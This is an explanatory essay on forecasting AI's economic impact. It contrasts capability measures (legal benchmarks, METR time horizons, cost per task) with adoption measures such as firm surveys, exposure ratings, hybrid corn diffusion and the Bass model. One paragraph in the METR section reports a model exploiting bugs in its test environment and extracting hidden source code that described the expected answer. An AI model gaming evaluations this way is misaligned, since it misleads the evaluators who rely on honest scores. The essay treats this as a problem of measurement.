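# Separating capability curves from adoption curves when forecasting AI's economic impact

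## From what AI can do to what the economy produces

Forecasts of the economic impact of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on two kinds of measurement. A capability curve tracks what the best available AI systems can do under stated test conditions. An adoption curve tracks how many people or firms use a technology, or how much of their work they do with it. AI researchers mostly watch capability, while economists mostly watch adoption and its results, and at the end of 2026 the two kinds of measurement give very different impressions.

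AI capability has advanced faster than the tests used to measure it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, observe that within two years of a leading benchmark's release, the best systems often score too high for it to tell them apart. (A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions for comparing models.) They also cite a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts saw only a 30 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026.

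Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), staff economists at the US Federal Reserve, cite that proof in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* as a sign that AI already speeds up research, but they find only small effects on aggregate productivity so far. Part of the reason is that most firms don't report using AI. About a quarter of US businesses with employees told the Census Bureau that they had used it in the two weeks to November 1, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The Federal Reserve economists still think large and lasting productivity effects are likely. These views are compatible because a good deal has to happen before a capable model changes national output.

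### The steps in between

The table sets out that chain, with the question each step raises for a single task, the review of a contract.

| Step | The question for contract review | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system does the task in a test | Does it find the right clauses in sample contracts? | Capability curve |
| It does the task reliably in a workplace | Does it find them every time, in a firm's own contracts? | Capability curve, though few tests reach this far |
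| It does the task more cheaply than a person | Is the total bill, with checking, below the lawyer's? | Capability curve, set against wages |
| Firms take it up | Does the legal department use it at all? | Adoption curve (reach) |
| Firms use it on much of their work | What share of contracts goes through it? | Adoption curve (intensity) |
| Firms reorganise the work | Do the lawyers' duties change around it? | Neither curve |
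| The gain appears in statistics | Does measured output per hour rise? | Neither curve |

A rough way to sort the rows is to ask whether each fact would still hold if nobody had bought the system. A model's accuracy on sample contracts would, and so, for the most part, would its error rate on a firm's own files and its price per contract. Reliability and cost therefore count as capability, though the boundary is blurred because a firm's documents and instructions affect how reliably a model works, and local wages determine whether it is cheap. Take-up and share of work are facts about users. Firms reorganise in response to a technology, and the results appear in the statistics.

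Sarma and colleagues use a coarser scheme of three stages, in which a capability first exists, then enters widely used products or workflows, and later begins to have measurable effects on productivity, labour markets or security. Using more stages helps because a technology can stall at any point. The order is more logical than chronological, since many firms buy a tool before anyone has shown that it is reliable and learn whether it is by using it.

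### Reviewing a contract

Lawyers review a contract to find what it commits each side to and what is wrong or missing. *CUAD* (2021) compares the most basic part of this work to searching for needles in a haystack, with a lawyer going through hundreds of pages by hand to find the relevant clauses. *CUAD* let researchers score that search by providing 510 contracts, some well over a hundred pages long, in which experts had labelled 13,101 clauses.

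Models have done well on tests of legal work for some time. *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers* (2024) compared language models with junior lawyers and outsourcing firms on ten real procurement contracts, using the kind of written checklist, or playbook, that legal teams work from. According to *A Few Good Clauses* (2026), by the same team, the models matched or beat the people on accuracy and took less time and money. On October 1, Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) listed the three best models at 88.3 to 88.6 percent on LegalBench, a wider set of legal reasoning tasks.

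Scores like these hold for the conditions of the test. One LegalBench task asks whether an insurance policy covers a claim. *Thomson* (2026) explains that the task's answer key comes from the votes of crowdworkers. A perfect score therefore means agreeing with lay readers, who may reach a different answer than a court would. Tests also don't cover every task. Before a contract is signed, lawyers "scrub" it, checking one last time for slips such as a misused defined term. This routine, painstaking work looks well suited to automation, but nobody had formally tested language models on it before *ContractScrub*, a benchmark that experienced lawyers helped build.

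A legal department needs every part of a contract right, every time. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) compared ten models on 30 contracts, each requiring 17 judgments, and the median model got 79.9 percent of the judgments right. If errors were independent, a model at that level would get all 17 right in about 2 of every 100 contracts, and even a model with 99 percent accuracy would make at least one error in about 16 of every 100. Real errors probably cluster in the harder contracts, so the true share of error-free contracts should be higher, but a respectable average still leaves a lot to check. The study also collected twelve answers to each of 30 further questions from seven of the models, and counted how often a model was right all twelve times. Average accuracy and this consistency turned out to be different things, and most benchmarks report only the average.

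The kind of error matters too, because a lawyer who checks only the passages a model flags won't see a clause it missed. *ContractEval* (2025), which tested 19 models on 41 categories of legal risk, separately counts how often a model wrongly reports that a contract has no relevant clause.

**At a lower cost.** Here the raw comparison is lopsided. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes an AI agent that drafts legal work across 24 practice areas. Its computing cost came to $0.81 a matter, against an estimated $4,399 for a lawyer at $349 an hour, or about 12.6 hours. Neither figure includes review, and the paper's standard for releasing the work is that every material fact, deadline and number must survive it. The agent fell short of that standard, so the paper treats it as an assistant to a supervising lawyer. (It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models have come out since.)

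Checking therefore decides the gain per use, meaning the fall in the cost or time of a piece of work when someone does it with AI. In terms of cost:

gain per use = 1 − (m + w × r) / (w × h)

where m is the price of running the model, w the lawyer's hourly rate, r the hours of checking and h the hours the job takes without AI. With the figures above and three hours of checking, the gain is 76 percent. With ten hours it is 21 percent, and past 12.6 hours the firm loses money by using the tool. Making the model free would change none of these results by even a tenth of a percentage point. In work of this kind a cheaper model adds almost nothing to the gain, whereas a more reliable one, which a lawyer can safely check faster, adds a great deal.

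**Take-up.** Even if the calculations favor the software, legal teams still have to agree to use it. *A Few Good Clauses*, from the team whose models had matched junior lawyers two years earlier, lists obstacles to running a model on an outside company's servers: control over confidential data, security review, unpredictable bills, changing model versions, and doubt about whether the service will still exist in some years. These obstacles are unrelated to whether the model can find a clause, but they lengthen the adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming available and a given firm using it.

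A company can also adopt a tool but use it very little. In *AI adoption in 2026*, Benaich (2026) points out that a company may pay for a subscription its staff rarely open, or use AI in one team while the others work as before.

**Intensity.** Economists separate reach, the share of firms or people who use a technology at all, from intensity, how much those users use it. Reach can be high while intensity is low. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 percent of the firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week. To capture this difference, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, measures use at three levels: the firm, its business functions and workers' tasks. A company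 whose marketing staff write copy with a chatbot counts as an AI user even if its lawyers read every contract by hand.

A hypothetical example with plausible numbers shows how much intensity matters. Suppose a company's lawyers spend 30 percent of their hours on contract review, use an AI tool on half of the contracts, and save 40 percent of the time on each of those. They then free 6 percent of their hours (0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4). If lawyers work 1 percent of the company's hours, the company frees 0.06 percent of its total hours.

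**Reorganisation.** For each lawyer, 6 percent is about two and a half hours a week, scattered between other tasks. To get more out of the tool, the department has to change how it works. Someone has to write down the playbook precisely enough for a model to apply it, and decide which clauses a person must always read. The department also has to work out what junior lawyers should do, and how they will learn, once they no longer do the first read-through. Spending on redesigned work, training, data and software is called complementary investment. The department spends the money immediately, and the returns come later, if at all.

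### What the statistics count

The contract barely shows up in the last row of the table. A company's legal department doesn't sell its work, so statisticians don't record the contracts it reviews. The saving appears in the statistics only if the company produces more of what it sells, or produces the same amount with fewer hours of work.

Output is the value of the goods and services a country produces in a given period, minus the value of the materials and services used to make them, adjusted for price changes. It is usually measured by gross domestic product. Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked or by the number of workers. It rises when output grows faster than labour or shrinks more slowly. Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expect, on average, that AI will raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over three years and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Together,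 these forecasts imply that output per worker will rise by about 1.5 percent, close to the 1.4 percent productivity gain the executives forecast when asked directly.

Labour productivity can also go up simply because workers have more equipment. Total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, takes that effect out. In the standard accounting,

growth of labour productivity = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income) × (growth of capital per hour worked).

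If capital's share of income is a third and capital per hour grows by 3 percent, labour productivity rises by 1 percent even without a gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how efficiently firms use labour and capital. A legal department that buys an AI system raises its output per hour if the system saves time, but raises TFP only if the time saved is worth more than the system costs to own and run.

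AI can also add to output more directly, because building data centres is itself production. Carollo and colleagues report that investment in data centres and their chips has risen sharply, and that AI model companies already account for a noticeable share of the software industry's gross output. Growth from these sources is weak evidence that people have changed how they do work such as reviewing contracts.

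The case for expecting much more depends on AI being a general-purpose technology, a term economists also use for electricity and the computer. The Federal Reserve economists define such a technology as one that spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving, and so adds to productivity growth for many years. They judge that AI appears to have all three traits. Of these, continued improvement is a matter of capability and wide spread is a matter of adoption, so a technology could meet one condition long before the other.

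### Conflating the curves

Forecasters conflate the curves when they treat a measure of capability as a measure of adoption, or the reverse, or treat either as a measure of economic impact. Sarma and colleagues say that mixing capability, use and social effect is a critical source of confusion in forecasts of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people. In their example, a researcher predicts such a system by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right.

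The error can make a forecaster expect too much too soon. Going from "models match junior lawyers at contract review" to "junior lawyers will shortly be out of work" skips every row of the table after the first. The 2024 comparison concluded from the models' accuracy, speed and cost that they would disrupt junior lawyers and outsourcing firms. That may well prove correct, but those measures don't show when it would happen.

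A small economic effect also doesn't show that AI is weak, because a large gain per use can add up to little if people don't use it much. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had changed neither employment nor productivity at their firms over three years. If AI doubled an executive's speed during the hour and a half a week they spend using it, it would save them another hour and a half. That is under 4 percent of a forty-hour week, and few people would notice it in their firm's results. Staff may use AI more than executives do, so this calculation is only a rough guide.

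Adoption depends partly on capability, even when the two are forecast separately. Better and cheaper models give firms more reason to adopt, and Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the long delays of earlier technologies will recur, since software spreads almost instantly over the internet and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. A disappointing result can also be evidence of limited capability. A legal department that never tried an AI tool would look the same in productivity figures as one that tried it for six months, caught it missing clauses and went back to reading by hand.

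## What a capability curve measures

People who say "AI can do" a job may mean that it passes a test, works reliably in a workplace, or costs less than a person. These are the first three steps between a model and its effect on economic statistics, and each needs its own evidence. Published curves provide plenty of evidence about tests, a fair amount about cost, and little about reliability at work.

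### Benchmark scores

The simplest capability curve plots the best score on a fixed set of questions against time. Such a curve can approach its maximum quickly, as it did for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI. The benchmark's hardest level, Tier 4, consists of research-level problems whose answers a computer can check. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. By September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

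The curve can only be flat from here on, because scores stop at 100 percent. Someone who didn't know this could mistake the flat stretch for a slowdown, although AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow in that same month. The steep part is hard to interpret too. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that talk of exponential progress needs a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same rise in temperature, and that AI capability has no such scale. The climb from 5 to 50 percent on Tier 4 may have taken more or less progress than the climb from 50 to 97.6, depending on how many easier problems the mathematicians happened to write. So although the score rose almost twentyfold in 14 months, it makes no sense to say that mathematical ability did. A higher score is decent evidence that one model is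 better than another at this kind of mathematics, but poor evidence of how much better.

Leaked test questions also make some scores too high. Sarma and colleagues point to evidence that questions from widely used benchmarks have ended up in training data, so a model may have memorized an answer it appears to work out.

For economic forecasts, the choice of tasks matters more than any of this. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and is rewarded when it succeeds. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this method has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Checkable answers also make a task easier to include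 in a benchmark. Benchmarks therefore fill up with the tasks on which training works best, and forecasters who use them to estimate the pace of progress in office work generally will probably overestimate that pace.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, a scale that, unlike a percentage score, doesn't stop at 100. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time.

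To estimate it, METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each task. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve relates success to the logarithm of the human time, which amounts to

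p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. The horizon is thus a measure of difficulty. It has nothing to do with how long the model runs, and agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) usually finish several times faster than a person.

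A 50 percent horizon is an average across tasks of that length, and a model's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For an employer, this is better than a 50 percent chance on every task if someone can tell in advance which tasks the model always completes, and worse if nobody can, since retrying doesn't help with tasks it always fails.

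Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reported in October 2026 that the longest time horizon in METR's data was about 17.4 hours (95 percent confidence interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours), for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April. Among models released since 2023, the horizon doubled about every 129 days (interval 104 to 158), a rate of about sevenfold a year. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling every seven months, or a little over threefold a year.

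The same model's 80 percent horizon was only 3.1 hours. Those two points fix the curve, and the formula gives roughly 1.1 hours at 90 percent success and three and a half minutes at 99 percent. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, so the last figure extrapolates well beyond the data. It still gives a sense of how much shorter than two days a task must be if the user wants to stop checking the work. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, which would lengthen them without closing the gap.

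The growth rate of METR's time horizons has held up better than their level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR timed would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. There is little data on long tasks. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people that long. METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

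Cheating can distort the result more than all of these errors. In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 71 hours if those runs are excluded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

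METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that progress on some capabilities remains exponential, while models do worse on work that needs judgement. For example, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

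Even a perfectly measured horizon would cover a narrow range of work. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models perceived the screen poorly. It estimated that one 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR bases its task lengths on the time a newly hired or freelance worker would need, and an employee who knows the project would be faster. It adds that most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score, and that the agents it tested did worse when people judged their work as a whole.

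### Cost per task

The third kind of curve holds a benchmark score fixed and tracks the price of reaching it. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that this price has been falling about 13-fold a year. In its example, a PhD-level science test, the price of answering 75 percent of the questions correctly fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents a question within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the average.

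Earlier estimates vary even more. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the price per token (the unit of text providers charge for) fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study it reviews found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another. A single rate for "the price of AI" hides most of this variation, although every estimate shows a steep fall. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less, so a high price for a given ability doesn't last long.

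Spending on AI can still rise while the price of last year's ability falls steeply, because buyers usually move to better models and give them longer jobs. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the heaviest use at $23,000 a day. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000, in the range of a well-paid engineer's salary. OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower than its list prices, and it may get far more than a second researcher's work for the money.

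A price curve also leaves out the wage of the person who would otherwise do the work. Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *The Jagged Global Economy*, put the average monthly white-collar wage at $7,778 in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjusting for local prices. A system that did an office worker's job for $3,000 a month would be cheaper than a person in the United States and more expensive than one in India, though its capability would be the same in both. And the price of running a model excludes the cost of checking its output, which was nearly the whole cost in the legal example.

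### Reliability at work

Most jobs are chains of steps, and errors accumulate along them as they do across the 17 judgments in a contract. Suppose an agent gets each step right 90 percent of the time, each step depends on the one before, and nobody corrects anything. Over twenty steps its chance of reaching the end without an error is

0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. At 95 percent per step it is 36 percent, and to finish nine jobs in ten the agent would need about 99.5 percent. The arithmetic assumes independent errors and no recovery. An agent that notices and repairs four out of five of its own mistakes raises its effective reliability per step from 90 to 98 percent, and its chance of finishing from 12 to 67 percent. This is why agents that test their own work have done so well in programming, where a failed test exposes the mistake.

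An agent that gets each step right 90 percent of the time makes two mistakes in twenty steps on average. It may still help a colleague who spots and fixes those mistakes as they occur. Whether 90 percent reliability is good enough depends on how easily someone can check each step.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has unusually direct figures on unattended work because they come from jobs that the company's researchers gave its agents. In October 2026 the agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

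The difference between 79 and 25 percent has a large effect on cost. If each attempt costs c, checking it costs k, and an attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of one good result is

(c + k) / p

assuming that repeated attempts are independent. Say that a researcher needs half an hour to check a result. At 79 percent she spends about 38 minutes of checking per success. At 25 percent she spends two hours, as long as the shorter of these tasks would have taken her by hand. Since some tasks fail every time, the true figure is probably worse.

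OpenAI's two posts on the subject also show how much the meaning of "can do" can vary. In September OpenAI (2026) announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Two months later it reported a success rate below 50% on tasks of two to four hours. Both statements can be true, because a system can complete some tasks that take days and still fail at many that take a few hours.

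*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR's benchmark trend. Naam estimates that extrapolating METR's curve to September 1, 2026 gives an 80 percent time horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the horizon he derives from OpenAI's data and 177 times the one he derives from Google's. This implies that the agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The ratios depend on his method, which predicts time horizons from a different index of benchmark scores, and he discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff assign may be impossible. Even if his estimate were off by a factor of ten, a wide gap would remain between the benchmark and the workplace.

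Other tests built from real jobs give similar results. In the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare an agent's work on freelance projects, from architectural drawings to video animation, with a paid professional's. The best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on its own staff's work, and its *Our latest work* reports that none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's general capability index. The scores on these tests are low but rising fast. They also form capability curves, and these are more useful for economic purposes than a mathematics score.

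### METR's trials with developers

A more demanding test of usefulness is whether people work faster with AI than without it. METR ran such a test in early 2025, when its time-horizon curve was already rising steeply. It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on large open-source projects they knew well, most of them for years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools, because developers would otherwise use AI on the tasks that suit it.

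The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. They knew their projects better than the models did and accepted fewer than half of the suggestions, so much of their time went on prompting, waiting, reading and correcting. The slowdown is out of date as a measure of what AI tools do, since the models of early 2025 are many generations old, but the developers' misjudgement is still relevant. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it cited its earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers as one reason to give little weight to a survey about the use of Anthropic's models.

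A longer replication was under way by the time of METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), and METR published the results in February 2026. Developers who had taken part in the first trial now finished tasks about 18 percent faster with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. New recruits finished 4 percent faster with AI, and the interval again included zero.

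METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Some declined to take part, and others withheld the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, which are likely to be the tasks where AI helps most. This left a sample of people and tasks with less to gain from AI. Adoption had begun to make gain per use harder to measure, since a trial needs people who are willing to work without the tool, and fewer people are willing as the tool becomes more useful. METR decided to change the experiment's design.

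### Task exposure ratings

None of these curves shows how much of the economy's work AI could affect. A score on mathematics problems, for example, has no obvious conversion into hours of bookkeeping. Economists estimate this using task exposure, a rating of how much of a job's work AI could speed up or do, whether or not anyone uses it for that work.

Eloundou and colleagues (2024) popularised the method for language models in *GPTs are GPTs*. They took the US government's list of tasks for each occupation and asked whether a language model could at least halve the time each task takes without loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, answered using a description of what models could do (such as summarise medium-length documents) and could not do (such as repair physical equipment). They rated each task as exposed to the model directly, exposed only if someone built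 further software around the model, or not exposed.

A job's exposure score depends heavily on how the rating treats tasks that need extra software. In a job of ten equally weighted tasks, three might be exposed directly, four only with extra software, and three not at all. The job scores 30 percent if only direct exposure counts, 50 percent if the software-dependent tasks get half weight, and 70 percent if they get full weight. The software may not exist yet, so part of what the rating counts as technically possible depends on investment that firms have yet to make.

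Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 percent could have at least half affected. These figures describe technical feasibility, though readers have often read them as predictions of job losses.

Later work has widened the coverage. The International Labour Organization, a UN agency, built ratings for an international list of occupations, starting from 29,753 tasks in Polish data. It asked 1,640 workers about the automation potential of a sample of 2,861 tasks, had experts review the answers, and trained a model to rate the rest. Murugan and colleagues use those ratings to compute an average for each of 141 countries:

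national exposure = Σ (workers in occupation × exposure of occupation) / all workers

The index ranges from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, mostly because office work makes up a much larger share of employment in rich countries. The share is 61 percent in the United States and 5 percent in Mozambique. The paper describes the index as "not a forecast of adoption, wages, or net employment losses."

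Murugan and colleagues compared national exposure ratings with usage figures from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and more exposed countries used AI more on all three measures. In the Anthropic data, an extra 0.10 of exposure was associated with 12 times as much use of Claude per person of working age. Exposure rises 2.6-fold across the full range from Burundi to Luxembourg, and that relationship implies about a 300-fold rise in use. Exposure alone can hardly explain so large a difference. Rich countries also have better internet connections, more computers and more money for subscriptions, and national income by itself accounts for 77 percent of the variation in exposure. The ratings help show where AI use is likely to concentrate, but not when.

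An occupation's average exposure can also mislead. Two occupations can each have half their tasks exposed, but in one of them the exposed tasks may feed into a step that only a person can do. Speeding up the earlier tasks there lengthens the queue at that step and may add little to output. Exposure ratings also reflect capability at a single date, so those based on GPT-4 understate what a late-2026 model can do, though their neglect of checking and reliability biases them upward. Observed exposure avoids some of these problems by counting only tasks with substantial recorded use. Models of AI's economic effect often take exposure as one input among several.

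The ratings are based on a person's or a model's judgement that AI would save a certain amount of time. The developers in METR's study made the same kind of judgement about tasks they had just finished, and were wrong by about 39 percentage points.

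## What an adoption curve measures

An adoption curve usually starts as a simple count. Someone asks a sample of firms or farmers whether they use a technology, or how much of their output comes from it, and plots the share against time. The plots often look like a stretched S, so economists fit them with a logistic curve:

share = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − t0)))

Here t is the date and K is the ceiling, the level at which the share flattens. The midpoint t0 is when the share reaches half the ceiling, and b sets the speed. The share grows at a rate of b × share × (1 − share/K) a year, which is small at first because there are few users and small at the end because few future adopters remain. Going from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling takes about 4.4/b years, which is a little over four years when b is 1 and nearly nine when b is 0.5.

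### Hybrid corn

The classic case is hybrid corn, which American farmers adopted from the 1930s on. Hybrid seed, made by crossing inbred lines, yielded roughly 15 to 20 percent more per acre than older varieties. It cost two to three times as much, and farmers had to buy it every year because seed saved from a hybrid crop is unsuitable for replanting.

In *Hybrid Corn* (1957), Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each of 31 states. Each curve summarized a state's history as a starting date, a rate of growth and a ceiling. He defined the starting date as the year a state reached 10 percent of its ceiling. These numbers varied between states.

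| State | Reached 10% of its ceiling | Speed (b) | Years from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Ceiling (share of corn acreage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa | 1936 | 1.02 | 4.3 | 100% |
| North Dakota | 1939 | 0.43 | 10.2 | 65% |
| Louisiana | 1945 | 0.45 | 9.8 | 53% |
| Georgia | 1948 | 0.50 | 8.8 | 80% |

Georgia started twelve years after Iowa mainly because its farmers had no hybrids worth adopting. Hybrids bred for Iowa did badly in the South, so breeders had to develop new ones for each region. Good southern hybrids didn't appear until the mid-1940s. Seed companies went first to the areas where they expected to sell the most, which is why commercial production took off in Iowa and Illinois even though the decisive breeding work was done in Connecticut. Griliches also recorded the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded the old varieties in official field tests, which amount to a capability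 measure for seed. Ranking areas by that year gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the 10 percent date (a correlation of 0.93), and hybrids reached the test milestone about two years earlier on average.

The speed of adoption depended on how much farmers stood to gain. Hybrids raised yields by a similar percentage everywhere, so a 20 percent gain meant 12 extra bushels an acre on land that had produced 60, but only 4 on land that had produced 20. Farmers with more acres of corn also gained more in total. Earlier yield and corn acreage per farm together accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states. A larger gain gave farmers more reason to switch, and it was also easier to notice, because it takes fewer harvests to be sure of a 12-bushel difference than a 4-bushel one.

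The same variables accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in ceilings. Every farmer profited from switching where the average gain was high, but some would have lost money where it was low. Many southern farmers grew corn only to feed their households and a few animals. They had no market for a larger crop and often had idle land, so a higher yield per acre was worth little to them.

Griliches's account has its critics. Sutch (2008), in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, argued that the early hybrids were no better than the seed farmers already had, and that farmers switched because of the drought of 1936 and promotion by the US Department of Agriculture. Meyers and Rhode, in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found that hybrids did withstand extreme heat better in Iowa, but not in other states. They also point out that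 Griliches left out seed prices, although hybrid seed fell from about 3.5 times the price of ordinary seed in the late 1930s to 1.8 times in the mid-1950s. Some of the excellent fit of Griliches's curves may come from how the data were produced, because the department told the statisticians who estimated the acreage to smooth doubtful figures with a growth curve. Griliches read their correspondence and concluded that this had made little difference.

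The ceilings are the most instructive part for a forecaster. Griliches chose them by eye, trying different values until the points fell on a straight line on special graph paper. In 1957 he put Louisiana's ceiling at 53 percent and Mississippi's at 60. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, expected the South to settle at 70 to 80 percent and warned that better hybrids would move a ceiling. Dixon (1980), in *Hybrid Corn Revisited*, returned to the question with later data. By then, according to Meyers and Rhode, hybrids had passed the old ceilings and reached nearly 100 percent almost everywhere. Griliches's curves had fitted the earlier data almost perfectly, but their ceilings were far too low in several states.

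### Why adoption follows an S

Griliches treated the logistic curve as a convenient summary and declined to argue for one S-shaped formula over another. Economists and marketing scholars have since offered several explanations of the shape. These explanations differ on how adoption responds when a technology improves faster, so the choice between them matters for forecasting.

One explanation is that people copy users. The marketing scholar Frank Bass gave it its best-known form in 1969:

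dF/dt = (p + q × F) × (1 − F)

F is the share of eventual users who have already adopted, p is the rate at which holdouts adopt on their own initiative, and q is how strongly existing users influence holdouts to adopt. Multiplying F by the ceiling K gives the share of the whole population that has adopted. With p at 0.03 and q at 0.4, holdouts adopt at 3 percent a year at the start and 23 percent a year once half of the eventual users have adopted. New adoptions peak after about six years. Lowering p to 0.01 moves the peak to nine years, because there are fewer early users to copy. If p is zero and a few users already exist, the curve is exactly logistic.

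Corn farmers behaved somewhat like this. They watched their neighbours' fields, and almost none of them planted hybrids on all their land the first time. But the formula has no term for product quality, so a better seed or AI model changes the forecast only if the forecaster decides that it raises p, q or the ceiling.

The second explanation is that users differ in what they gain, so they adopt one by one as the price falls. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), calls models of this kind rank or probit models. Suppose a tool is worth $50,000 a year to the average firm, and its value across firms follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of $15,000. At a price of $80,000, 2 percent of firms buy it. As the price falls by $10,000 a year, the share rises to 9, 25, 50, 75, 91 and 98 percent.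 Adoption follows an S-curve even though the price falls steadily and no firm copies another, because most firms are near the middle of the bell curve.

Narayanan and Pace (2025), in *Can the Nexus of Scaling Laws Coupled with Constant or Variable Elasticity*, reach a similar result without any differences between buyers. In their model a customer divides purchases between an old product and a new one whose price falls at a constant percentage rate. The new product's share then follows a logistic curve with

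b = σ × m

where m is the rate at which the price falls and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily the customer switches when relative prices change. Contracts, established suppliers and the need for testing all lower σ. A gain in quality at a constant price works like a price cut, so in this model faster capability growth means faster adoption.

Epoch AI estimates that the price of achieving a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year, which corresponds to an m of about 2.6. With σ at 1, AI would go from 10 to 90 percent of purchases in under two years, much faster than anything in the data on firms. Customers may switch reluctantly, or m may be too high, because the price that matters to a firm includes the cost of checking the model's work and falls much more slowly than the price of the model.

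### Waiting for a better version

The third explanation is that firms wait because they expect a better version soon, so faster progress can delay adoption.

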